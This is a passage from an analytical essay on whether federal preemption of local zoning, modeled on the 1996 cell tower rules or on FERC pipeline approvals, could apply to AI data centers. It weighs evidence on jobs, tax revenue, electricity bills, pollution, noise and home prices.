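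Her main evidence is radioactive waste. A 1982 law required the Energy Department to propose sites for the most dangerous kind, which is mostly spent reactor fuel. A state could veto the selection of a site within its borders, but Congress could override the veto. States fought every proposal, so in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, on federal land in Nevada. It formally approved the site in 2002. The government spent billions of dollars on studies and construction while Nevada and others fought the project in court and in Congress. The Obama administration gave up on it in 2009, and the waste remains at power plants and other facilities around the country.

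Congress took the opposite approach to low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and tools. A 1980 law left disposal to the states, as the governors had asked, and encouraged them to share sites by region. The states built nothing, so in 1985 Congress added rewards, surcharges and a rule that a state without a place for its waste would eventually have to take ownership of it. New York chose five candidate sites, met strong resistance at each and sued. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down the ownership rule. When Ostrow wrote in 2011, no regional group had opened a site.

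Ostrow thinks the 1996 Act succeeded because it left decisions with local boards but made them answer to a federal judge. She thinks this arrangement makes boards consider people outside the town and makes the result look fairer to those who lose. She measures success by the growth in cell sites after 1996, but rising demand for phones can explain most of that growth. The waste cases are therefore stronger evidence against full preemption than the growth in cell sites is for process preemption.

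The Act didn't end the tower fights either. In *Data Centers*, Carson Kyhl recalls that towns resisted the 1996 law and that community opposition set the pace of network expansion for nearly a decade. Kyhl worked on tower permits at the time and now sells permitting services, so he has reason to stress how hard permits are to get. The industry's own count grew nearly fivefold in five years, which doesn't look slow.

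A low-level waste site opened in Andrews County, Texas, the year after Ostrow's article, for a regional group of Texas and Vermont. County voters had approved a $75 million bond for it by three votes. The case weakens her claim that leaving siting to the states can't work, but it fits her larger point that a project needs some local consent.

She cautions that waste sites and towers are "fundamentally different" because hazardous waste inspires a dread that towers don't, and she doesn't claim that process preemption could overcome that dread. She considers wind farms a better candidate, since neighbors object to them for ordinary reasons such as noise, views and property values. Most complaints about data centers are also of this kind, along with worries about water and electricity bills.

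But Ostrow reports that wind power had overwhelming support in national surveys, and cites research that lists wide agreement on the need for a facility among the features of successful siting. The Economist/YouGov poll from August showed that data centers don't have that agreement. If Congress passed a law modeled on the tower rules, it would be asking towns to accept data centers for the country's benefit even though much of the country doesn't want them.

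### Pipelines and power lines

Full preemption has worked better for gas pipelines than for nuclear waste. A company applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to build an interstate pipeline, and FERC rarely refuses. Its approval overrides local zoning. Since 1947, federal approval has also let the company take land along the route by *eminent domain*, forcing the owner to sell at a price that a court can set.

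States keep some power over pipelines through other federal laws, especially the Clean Water Act. In 2018 FERC approved the PennEast pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. New Jersey wouldn't give up land it owned along the route, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the company could take it. Three months later PennEast canceled the pipeline because it still didn't have New Jersey's water permits.

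Congress tried something weaker for long-distance power lines. Under a 2005 law, the Energy Department can designate areas that badly need transmission, and in those areas FERC can approve a line that a state has held up. Ostrow lists the law as giving FERC exclusive authority over some corridors, but in practice that authority has been a last resort. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit ruled that FERC could act if a state sat on an application for more than a year, but not if the state rejected it. Congress extended FERC's authority to rejected lines in 2021. More than twenty years after the original law, FERC doesn't appear to have approved any lines this way.

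Both models deal with a problem that data centers don't have. A pipeline or power line has to cross every county between its two ends, so one county that refuses can stop the whole project, and the counties in the middle may get little from it. This makes it easier to defend taking the decision away from them. A data center sits in one place, so a county that refuses it blocks only that project.

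Gas terminals, over which FERC also has exclusive authority, are a closer match to AI data centers. A terminal is a single site with a large local impact, and developers build few of them. But a terminal needs a deep harbor and a pipeline connection, and only a limited number of places in the country have both. AI campuses need a lot of power, which developers can find or build in many more places.

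A last-resort power like the one for transmission lines would be the easiest of these to adapt. Congress could have the Energy Department designate areas with spare electricity and let FERC approve a data center there if local officials refused or stalled. The history of the 2005 law suggests that federal officials might hesitate to use such a power.

### The 1996 Act, rewritten for data centers

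Suppose Congress copied the tower rules instead. A faithful version would look something like this.

| Limit on local government in the 1996 Act | The same limit for data centers |
|---|---|
| Local zoning authority stands, apart from the limits below | The same |
| No unreasonable discrimination among companies that provide equivalent wireless services | No unreasonable discrimination among companies that provide equivalent computing services |
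| No prohibiting wireless service, outright or in effect | No prohibiting AI computing services, outright or in effect |
| A decision within a reasonable time | The same |
| Refusals in writing, with substantial evidence | The same |
| No regulation based on radio emissions that meet federal limits | No regulation based on environmental effects that meet federal limits |
| A right to sue within 30 days, with a fast hearing in federal court | The same |

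In June, Monterey Park voters banned all data centers citywide. The ban is a good test because it is about as complete a refusal as a city can make.

The discrimination clause wouldn't block the ban, because the ban treats all data centers alike. The clause would have more effect in a place like Loudoun County, where a newcomer could argue that the pause on approvals protects the companies already there. But the county could answer that the 200th data center puts more strain on the grid than the 20th did.

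If "prohibiting AI computing services" means keeping people in a town from using them, the prohibition clause, which ought to defeat a ban, would not stop any town from refusing to host a data center. A town that bans cell towers cuts off service to its own residents and to everyone driving through. Monterey Park's residents can use the same AI models as they did before the vote, because the computers are somewhere else, so the city's ban would be legal under that reading.

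Congress could try to fix this by preempting local rules that reduce the national supply of computing, but one city's ban would hardly ever do so. SemiAnalysis found that its forecast of construction by the largest technology companies had barely moved during the wave of opposition in early 2026. The tests that courts developed for towers would also favor the town. A carrier usually had to show that no less intrusive site would close its gap in coverage, so a data center developer would have to prove that no less intrusive site in North America would work.

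A different approach would give each town a share of the burden. Starting in 1975, New Jersey's courts did something similar for housing by requiring towns to make room for their fair share of the region's affordable homes. A region's need for homes depends on how many people live and work there, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many megawatts of AI computing a city of 60,000 people should provide for the country. A city with no spare power lines also couldn't provide them.

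Pennsylvania already has a simpler rule that doesn't depend on service. Its courts generally require every municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders, which helps explain why Bethlehem wrote new rules for data centers instead of banning them. If Congress adopted the same rule, Monterey Park would lose its ban. The city could still confine data centers to one industrial district, with strict limits on noise and size, and it might have no lot where a large one would fit. Developers would argue in court that this was effectively a ban, and a judge would again have to decide how much computing a city must accept.

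The deadline clause would have no effect in Monterey Park, because the developer withdrew in March and no application is pending. It could work elsewhere, but a campus would need a longer deadline than a tower. A utility can take a year or more to study whether it can supply a few hundred megawatts. If the clock started when the developer applied, a council might have to vote before anyone knew where the power would come from. Congress could avoid this by starting the clock after the utility finishes its study.

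The requirement to give written reasons would work well for boards, because planners can measure noise, truck traffic and distance from homes, and judges can check those measurements. It is harder to apply to a public vote, because voters give no reasons. As written, the clause covers refusals of applications, so it wouldn't apply to the ban. If Congress extended it to ballot measures, none could satisfy it, and residents would lose the method of refusal they used most successfully in 2026. Congress would have to address such votes explicitly, since the Ninth Circuit held in the Huntington Beach case that the 1996 Act's limits didn't apply to one.

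The emissions clause depends on federal standards that mostly don't exist for data centers. The FCC limits radio waves, so a town that gave up its say over them could at least rely on a national rule. Federal law regulates air pollution from turbines and backup generators, though the Mississippi case is partly about whether anyone will enforce it. There is no federal limit on a data center's noise or water use. The Environmental Protection Agency once had a noise control office, but it lost its funding in the early 1980s. A clause that protected only facilities within federal limits would therefore still let towns act on most of the residents' complaints. A clause that barred towns from regulating noise and water use would remove local protection without a federal standard to replace it.

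Some people voted for bans because they oppose AI itself. Like the fear of radio waves, that objection applies to every site equally. Supporters of a federal law would probably want to bar it as a reason to reject a site. Opponents would then raise other objections at hearings, as tower opponents did.

The right to sue would be the easiest part of the 1996 Act to apply to data centers. If the new law also ruled out damages, as the Act does for towers, and replaced the constitutional claims that developers bring now, it could protect places like Monroe Township, New Jersey, from demands for money.

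The procedural rules would still make sense for data centers, but the two clauses that most limited what a town could refuse would not. Nothing in the draft would overturn Monterey Park's ban. To do that, Congress would have to write a new rule against bans and defend it publicly, and it could not justify the rule as protecting service to residents.

### Whether the old law already applies

Some lawyers have looked for a way to use existing telecommunications law. Besides its limit on local tower rules, the 1996 Act includes Section 253, which bars states and localities from prohibiting any entity from providing a "telecommunications service" (quoted in Richman 2002, *Local Government, Federalism, and the Telecommunications Revolution*). American Action Forum's *Broadband Permitting Reform State and Local Preemption* describes the two limits as covering wired and wireless networks.

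WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies that include AI developers, sets out the argument that the Telecommunications Act covers data centers, along with its main weakness. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information without changing it. A "carrier hotel", a building where phone and internet companies connect their networks, might qualify. An AI model receives a question and sends back something different, which seems much closer to what the Act calls an information service. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that even home internet access is an information service.

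Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, has been more hopeful. He said in 2025 that the agency could use Section 253 where state or local rules effectively prohibit telecommunications, and that some AI services might be "too heavily regulated". The FCC has since asked for comments on whether the law applies to state regulation of AI. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, an article in the Federal Communications Law Journal, calls success "highly unlikely" and warns that interpreting the statute that broadly could greatly expand the agency's powers. All the uses of FCC preemption that Linebaugh reviews for Congress involve communications networks, such as broadband, cable and 5G. Since 2024, the courts have no longer deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

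Developers therefore mostly rely on broader claims. Their suits allege that officials exceeded their authority or violated due process and equal protection (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). They could also argue that a ban burdens interstate commerce more than it helps the town, but WilmerHale expects that to be hard to prove. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property right it claimed to have lost, though the developer can file again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

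### States that overrule their towns

Congress hasn't overridden local zoning of data centers, but states can, because towns get their zoning power from them. West Virginia is the clearest example. According to The Regulatory Review, its legislature justified banning local limits by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, reasons one might expect from Congress. Other states have taken smaller steps, such as making towns decide faster or narrowing the grounds for refusal.

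A dispute in Tucker County, West Virginia, shows how little residents may learn under such a law. In 2025, people there found out that a company wanted to build a gas power plant, apparently to supply a data center, when the company applied for a state air permit. It had blacked out much of the application, which the state approved that August.

The question is still open in Texas. In June 2026, San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, became the first in the state to ban data centers, by making them ineligible under its zoning. Residents were worried about the water and power supply. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

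The legislature could also act when it meets in January 2027, and it has overridden a city before. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned *fracking*, which extracts gas by forcing fluid into rock. By the following May, a state law had taken most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban in June. But the oil and gas industry had deep support in the Texas capitol. If Britschgi is right that governors and legislators are turning against data centers, San Marcos may be less likely to be overruled than Denton was.

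A state can also block data centers that a town wants. In October 2026 the city council of Umatilla, Oregon, declared a state of emergency because Governor Tina Kotek had paused data center permits statewide, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Umatilla has more than 20 data centers operating or under development, about a fifth of Oregon's total, and the city manager warned that the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. The resolution cleared the way for a lawsuit. Umatilla's residents have lost control of the decision, as a West Virginia county has, and in Umatilla the result will be fewer data centers than residents want.

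New York created a state office that can approve renewable energy projects over a town's refusal, because towns were blocking solar and wind farms. In October, John Rich, a country singer whom Trump appointed as an envoy to rural landowners, joined a discussion in New York at which an activist called for abolishing the office. People who want Washington to overrule towns on data centers may find that some of their allies have spent years defending local control against solar farms.

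English ministers already overrule councils on data centers. If a council refuses a developer's application, the developer can appeal to the national government, and ministers can take over the appeal and decide it themselves after a public inquiry. In May 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister in charge, approved a data center at Abbots Langley, north of London, that the local council had refused. She approved another near Iver in July. Campaigners challenged the Iver decision in court, and early in 2026 the government conceded that it had made a mistake about the need for an environmental assessment. The rules on environmental assessment still apply when ministers overrule a council.

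### What residents would keep

The two kinds of preemption would affect residents differently. Suppose a developer needs a special use permit to build a 300-megawatt campus outside Alder Falls, the imaginary town from the tower hearing.

Under process preemption, the town would still hold a hearing and the board would still vote, but by a deadline. The board could refuse a project because of noise if it had a noise study to support its decision. It would have trouble refusing because of electricity bills, which state utility regulators handle. Ostrow points out that overriding local zoning works as a subsidy for the developer, who no longer has to win over the neighbors with payments, a smaller building or a better design. Under process preemption, the board could still refuse some projects, so it would keep some power to bargain for changes such as a quieter cooling system.

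The 1996 Act doesn't require a carrier to tell the public anything, so a data center law copied from it wouldn't require a developer to reveal who was behind a campus. If the town's deadline began only after the developer had disclosed its tenant, its power demand and its source of water, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to disclose them early. Tucson's rule that documents must be public for 90 days before any meeting could fit within the 150 days that towns get to decide on a new tower.

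Full preemption on the gas pipeline model would move the decision to a federal commission. Residents of Alder Falls could send written comments, and commission staff might come to town to listen, but no locally elected official would vote. Residents could ask the commission to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court, where they would probably lose. Whether the state could still block the campus over water or air pollution would depend on a few words in the statute, as it did for PennEast.

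The same system could give residents a lot of information. Pipeline companies have to file their routes, main customers and environmental studies with FERC, which publishes most of the material. FERC also normally requires the compressor stations that push gas through a pipeline to keep their average noise at nearby homes to 55 decibels. Many rural counties have no noise limit that firm. If Congress gave data centers a commission with similar rules, residents of Alder Falls would probably know more about the campus than people in The Dalles knew about Google's. Their town board could comment on the project, as any member of the public could.

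## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A town that refuses a cell tower leaves some of its own residents with a poor signal, and those residents can vote the council out. In Westlake, the carrier's coverage gap was about 3.5 square miles. The loss is usually partial because other carriers and towers remain. Refusing a data center doesn't take away any AI service residents already have, but the town gives up tax revenue and some jobs, and economists have only recently tried to measure how many.

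### What a data center brings to its host

*New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings study by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. Counties that attracted data centers were already growing faster than others, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the data center's effect. Over ten years, a place's first large data center raised employment in data processing by 56% and in telecommunications by 43%. Those industries are small in most counties, so a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change.

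The Brookings study has a comparison group of only 52 canceled projects, against about 1,500 data centers, and its year-by-year estimates are noisy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the result isn't favorable to them.

Other researchers found larger gains. A team writing in Fortune in July 2026 compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Total employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and 3.5% in the longer term. In a county with 50,000 workers, 3.5% is 1,750 jobs, around ten times the Brookings figure. Part of the difference is probably growth that those counties would have had anyway. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that growth by predicting where data centers would grow from older facts about each county, such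 as its distance from long-distance fiber cables. They also found more employment, but the gain shrank by a third and was no longer statistically significant when they compared counties only with others in the same state.

The American Edge Project, a group that Meta formed, projects about 697,000 permanent jobs at American data centers, CBS News reported. The same group counts 2,788 data centers in development, which would be a 67% increase, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse*. If the jobs projection covers existing and planned data centers together, that is about 100 jobs each, close to the Brookings estimate. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, has created more than 300 operations jobs and had 1,300 construction workers at the peak, according to a caption in Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. But the campus cost more than $2.5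 billion, or roughly $8 million for each permanent job.

Tax revenue is the stronger local argument. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in 2024 that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five localities with the most established ones. The state's sales tax exemption for data centers, however, cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings. A county can therefore benefit substantially from a project that the state subsidizes.

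A developer can also afford to pay a town far more than a carrier could. A cell tower cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so a carrier had little to offer besides the signal. For campuses that the largest technology companies build for themselves, Bahar and Wright estimate that state incentives are only about 2% of construction spending, so the companies could presumably give up that much and still build. Umatilla, Oregon, wanted the revenue enough to declare an emergency when the state paused permits. Most towns that voted in 2026 did not want it that much, although few of them had a firm offer.

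### The health evidence on towers

The 1996 Act kept boards from acting on fears about radio waves, and the evidence since then mostly supports the assumption behind that rule. Surveys cited by the World Health Organization (WHO) measured exposure from cell antennas at 0.002% to 2% of international guideline levels, according to ITU's *Shaping smarter and more sustainable cities*. A more recent paper, *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure*, gives typical exposure as 0.001 to 0.1 watts per square meter indoors and in cities. The top of that range is 1% of the FCC's limit for the public at frequencies above 1,500 megahertz.

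In 2019 the WHO commissioned a series of reviews of the health research, carried out by 85 scientists. Elwood and Karipidis report in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (2026) that the reviews of human studies found no increase in brain cancer from mobile phones. The reviewers had moderate confidence in that result, the highest rating observational studies can get under their system. A phone held to the head exposes the brain to far more radiofrequency radiation than a tower down the street, so the result is also indirect evidence about towers. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues found no link between towers and leukemia or brain tumors in children, but they urge caution because few studies exist.

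The main dispute is over a WHO review that found strong evidence that radio waves caused two kinds of tumor in male rats, at whole-body doses well above what people normally receive. Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, considers that review flawed, and its *WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks from Everyday RF EMF Exposure* (2026) cites two newer studies, from Korea and Japan, that found no extra cancers. Critics disagree. In *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), they argue that the reviews don't show the radiation is safe. They also object that some reviewers belong to the international commission that recommends exposure limits. Ken Karipidis, for example, belongs to that commission, works for ARPANSA and helped write the review of human cancer studies.

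The safety of cellphone radiation has also become a political issue again. The US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is studying it, and the Food and Drug Administration has removed web pages that called the radiation safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study*. The FCC has not changed its position or its exposure limits.

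### Electricity bills

Residents' most common complaint about data centers is that they raise electricity bills, and researchers disagree about this more than about data centers' other harms. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered household electricity rates over the past decade, with a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity reducing average residential rates by about 0.4%. They estimate that growth between 2019 and 2024 left the average customer's rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

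Much of an electric bill covers wires, poles and power plants that cost the same however much power people use. A large new customer that buys power around the clock takes on part of that fixed cost. If the grid has room, or the utility can add capacity cheaply, everyone else pays a little less.

Comparing states directly would mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, which helps predict where data centers went but shouldn't affect power prices in other ways. Highway length is a fairly weak predictor, but a test designed for weak predictors gave the same result. Two of the paper's three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. Alvarez and colleagues found the opposite, that prices rose in counties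 with more data center growth, but that effect almost disappeared when they compared counties within the same state.

Neither result is much evidence about a grid that is short of power, and Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. This may already be happening in PJM, the grid region that serves 65 million people in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Brookings reports that the cost of power supply there rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers were responsible for nearly two-thirds of the increase. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centers have raised wholesale prices by 3% to 5% nationwide, and that prices could rise by 50% by 2028 if developers build what they have proposed and use it heavily. Household bills would rise by less, because wholesale power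 is only part of the bill. Goldman Sachs projected an increase of 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, according to a second July article in Fortune (2026).

The San Francisco Fed's *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) estimates that a modest data center boom would add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to national inflation in 2030, and perhaps nearly twice that if wind and solar power grow slowly.

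A town can do very little about its residents' electricity bills. If a town in Pennsylvania bans data centers, its residents still pay PJM's prices, including whatever data centers in Virginia add to them. Refusing a data center keeps out the building, as refusing a tower did, but it hardly affects the bill unless many other places refuse as well. Utility regulators are much better placed to deal with complaints about bills, because they can make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need.

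### Air, water and noise

Air pollution raises a similar problem, because most of it comes from power plants that may be far away. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, estimate that local air pollution from the average data center that opened between 2010 and 2023 causes $1.2 million in damage a year, compared with $4.9 million for those opening between 2024 and 2030. Nearly all the growth in damage they project comes from bigger and more numerous data centers, and only about 3% comes from changes in location, so moving the same projects around the country would barely change the total.

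A data center that generates its own power may do more harm to its neighbors' health. One such site in northern Virginia may cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year, according to a study described in Fortune in April 2026. That is more than ten times the average above. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a regional conservation group, commissioned the study, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how much the equipment runs. Ordinary backup generators run much less, and JLARC concluded in 2024 that they contributed little to regional pollution.

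Water use varies so much among data centers that supporters and opponents can both cite true figures. Reason describes a typical data center as using about as much water as an office building, and JLARC found that most in Virginia did. But Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, and the revised county study by Alvarez and colleagues found lasting increases in withdrawals by public water systems where data centers grew. A council needs the figures for the proposed cooling system.

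Noise is the most local harm from data centers and the closest to what boards handled with towers. JLARC found persistent noise problems at some sites near homes, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). Nobody appears to have measured data center noise consistently across the country, so each board has to rely on the developer's noise study or pay for its own.

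### House prices near towers and data centers

Tower opponents often predicted that house prices would fall. Bond and Squires's *Using GIS to Measure* estimated the effect from Florida sales records and each home's distance from a tower. Prices fell by just over 2% on average after a tower went up, and the effect nearly vanished about 200 meters away.

Studies in New Zealand found even less effect on home prices. *The impact of proximity to cell phone towers on residential property values* (Filippova and Rehm, 2011) found no link between proximity and price in Auckland-region sales from 2005 to 2007, except near poles with antennas on projecting arms in residential areas. *Cell phone towers and house prices in New Zealand* found no link in 9,715 sales in Christchurch. The Auckland exception suggests that buyers minded how a tower looked, and in Las Vegas, towers disguised as trees lowered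 prices less than others did. Disguising towers may therefore have protected neighbors' home values, though the amounts are small.

Studies of how data centers affect home prices conflict partly because they measure different areas. Prices tend to rise across whole counties, which helps owners and hurts buyers. Bahar and Wright found an increase of 2% to 5%, and Alvarez and colleagues also found increases. Liu's Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026), compared homes within 1.5 miles of data centers in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after completion. The average effect was close to zero. Small data centers made no difference, but mid-sized and large ones lowered prices by 1.3% to 1.8%, and rents fell too.

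Another study, which The Close summarizes, looked only at campuses of the largest cloud and AI companies. It found that nearby home prices dropped 6.8% and that the effect faded beyond about 14 kilometers (nearly 9 miles). If that is right, many of Liu's comparison homes were also losing value, and her estimate is too low.

Other studies found no loss in home values. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found that Northern Virginia homes closer to data centers sold for more in 2023. Keith Waters, who worked on the analysis, attributed this partly to good roads and other nearby amenities, and partly to data centers being in places most people don't know about. One year of sales can't show what those homes would have been worth without the data centers. An Indiana study for a proposed Sabey data center found that homes near four existing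 ones gained 42% between 2021 and 2026, against 41% in surrounding areas, according to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*. Lawrence Yun, chief economist of the National Association of Realtors, concluded that "there is no single data center effect", according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026).

The percentage losses near large data centers are mostly similar to the Florida result for towers, but the affected area is much larger. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers about 31 acres, and one with a radius of 1.5 miles covers about 4,500. If the 14-kilometer estimate holds up, the affected area is nearly 240 square miles, which would usually include several towns whose residents have no vote on the project.

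### Where the projects can go

A carrier had to build close to its customers and couldn't make up for a bad tower site by running a longer cable, so a refusal usually moved a tower a few blocks. Data center developers look for power, land and fiber, and they can add some of what a site lacks. The Quantum Frederick campus in Maryland, on 2,100 acres of former industrial land, has a 40-mile fiber connection, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

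But many developers are looking for power at the same time. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues add up company announcements and get about 430 gigawatts nationally by the end of 2030. They call this an upper bound because developers won't build all of it. Even so, a developer that has secured a few hundred megawatts from a utility has good reason to fight for that site before looking for another, as Beale did with Project Blue.

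Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned data centers are headed for census tracts with about a fifth of the population density of tracts without data centers. They did not find that data centers favor poorer areas, as many other unwanted facilities do. But a Realtor.com analysis, reported in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, found that large data centers opened in ZIP codes with above-average incomes until 2023 and have mostly opened in ZIP codes below the national median income in 2026. Both findings could be right, because the first covers data centers of all sizes. Roswell could afford to fight a tower in court for sixteen years, but the next data center fights will more often take place in counties with a part-time attorney and few people living near the site.

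### Fewer projects and no FCC

The wireless industry had about 250,000 cell sites by 2010. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used data listing 5,105 data center campuses, including those planned through 2030. An average of seven campuses opened each month from 2010 to 2025, and companies have announced enough for 65 a month from 2026 to 2030. Those that opened up to 2023 averaged 21 megawatts, and later ones average about 100.

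Even with these smaller numbers, a federal siting commission would be practical only for the largest campuses. Sixty-five a month is 780 a year, and a commission would need a very large staff to hold a serious hearing on each. The numbers also affect the politics. Nearly every member of Congress represented people with a dead spot on the way to work, but most districts will never be asked to host a gigawatt campus. Their members can therefore oppose one without their own voters noticing any loss.

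Wireless carriers also had a federal agency that had an interest in their building. The FCC's licenses set deadlines for offering service, so a town that refused a tower could keep a carrier from meeting a federal obligation. No federal agency licenses data centers or requires anyone to build them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, and the Environmental Protection Agency sets air pollution rules, but neither decides whether a data center may be built on a given private site. Congress would have to create that authority before an agency could expand it the way the FCC did for towers.

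### Opposition to AI itself

People who fought cell towers generally did not object to cell phones, and many wanted better reception from a tower somewhere else. Some opponents of data centers, however, object to AI itself. Real Estate News lists possible job losses to AI and environmental harm among the usual arguments against data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment.

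People who oppose data centers because they think AI is moving too fast have a sound but limited argument. AI companies need data centers to train and run their models, so the pace of automation depends partly on the pace of construction, as the American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* points out. These opponents can't vote on what an AI company trains next, so voting on a rezoning is one of their few ways to act on their view. But one refusal has almost no effect on the pace of automation, and the same reasoning would apply to data centers that mainly serve online shops and remote workers.

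It isn't clear how many opponents think this way. Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, blames a mix of ordinary resistance to nearby construction and "generalized techphobia". Data Center Watch most often recorded complaints about local effects such as bills and noise. Residents have practical reasons to emphasize these effects, since a board can act on a noise study more easily than on a fear of automation. Tower opponents learned to talk about views for the same reason, so the recorded complaints may understate how many data center opponents are motivated by such fears.

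Opposition to AI itself would be harder to resolve than any objection to towers. Moving a tower at least took it away from the parents who feared it, even if it worried other parents. Moving a data center to the next state does nothing for someone who opposes AI, and neither does a brick facade. They might even see a payment to the town as a bribe.

### Whether the differences are temporary

Someone could reply that mobile phones weren't a necessity during the first tower fights either. The industry counted roughly one subscriber for every ten Americans in mid-1995 and nearly one for each by 2010. Elwood and Karipidis report that more than half of New Zealand's population used mobile phones from about 2000 and almost everyone did from 2006. By the end of 2016 most American homes had no landline, according to federal health surveys, so a family in a dead spot could be unable to call an ambulance.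 If AI becomes as necessary, the argument goes, towns will come to accept data centers as they accepted towers.

Congress limited towns' power over cell tower siting in 1996, when most Americans had no mobile phone. Lawmakers can therefore act before voters depend on a technology, if they expect that voters will or believe that the country needs it for some other reason. A Congress convinced that AI was essential could limit towns' power over data centers just as early.

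Depending on AI wouldn't give people a reason to want a data center nearby. Everyone depends on electricity, but people still fight power plants because they would have power even if the plant were built elsewhere. AI use has already spread faster than mobile phone use had by 1995. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, about a third of American adults had used ChatGPT, yet the following year voters sided against data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them. Dependence on phones didn't end the tower fights either. Westlake refused its tower in 2024, though some people at the hearing wanted it because they needed the signal.

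Two developments could give data centers supporters of that kind. A national shortage of computing that made AI services expensive or slow would give people a reason to want more data centers built somewhere, though not in their own town. A use of AI that needs an answer within a few thousandths of a second, such as controlling vehicles or machines from a distance, would require servers nearby, but probably in small buildings that resemble a telephone exchange more than the campus in New Carlisle.

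Some of the other differences could fade sooner. If utilities build enough plants and lines, large new customers could again lower everyone's rates. Quieter fans and a grid connection would eliminate much of the noise and turbine exhaust, and Congress could create a siting agency. Opposition to AI is the hardest to forecast. It would probably grow if AI replaced many workers, which could happen while people were coming to depend on it.
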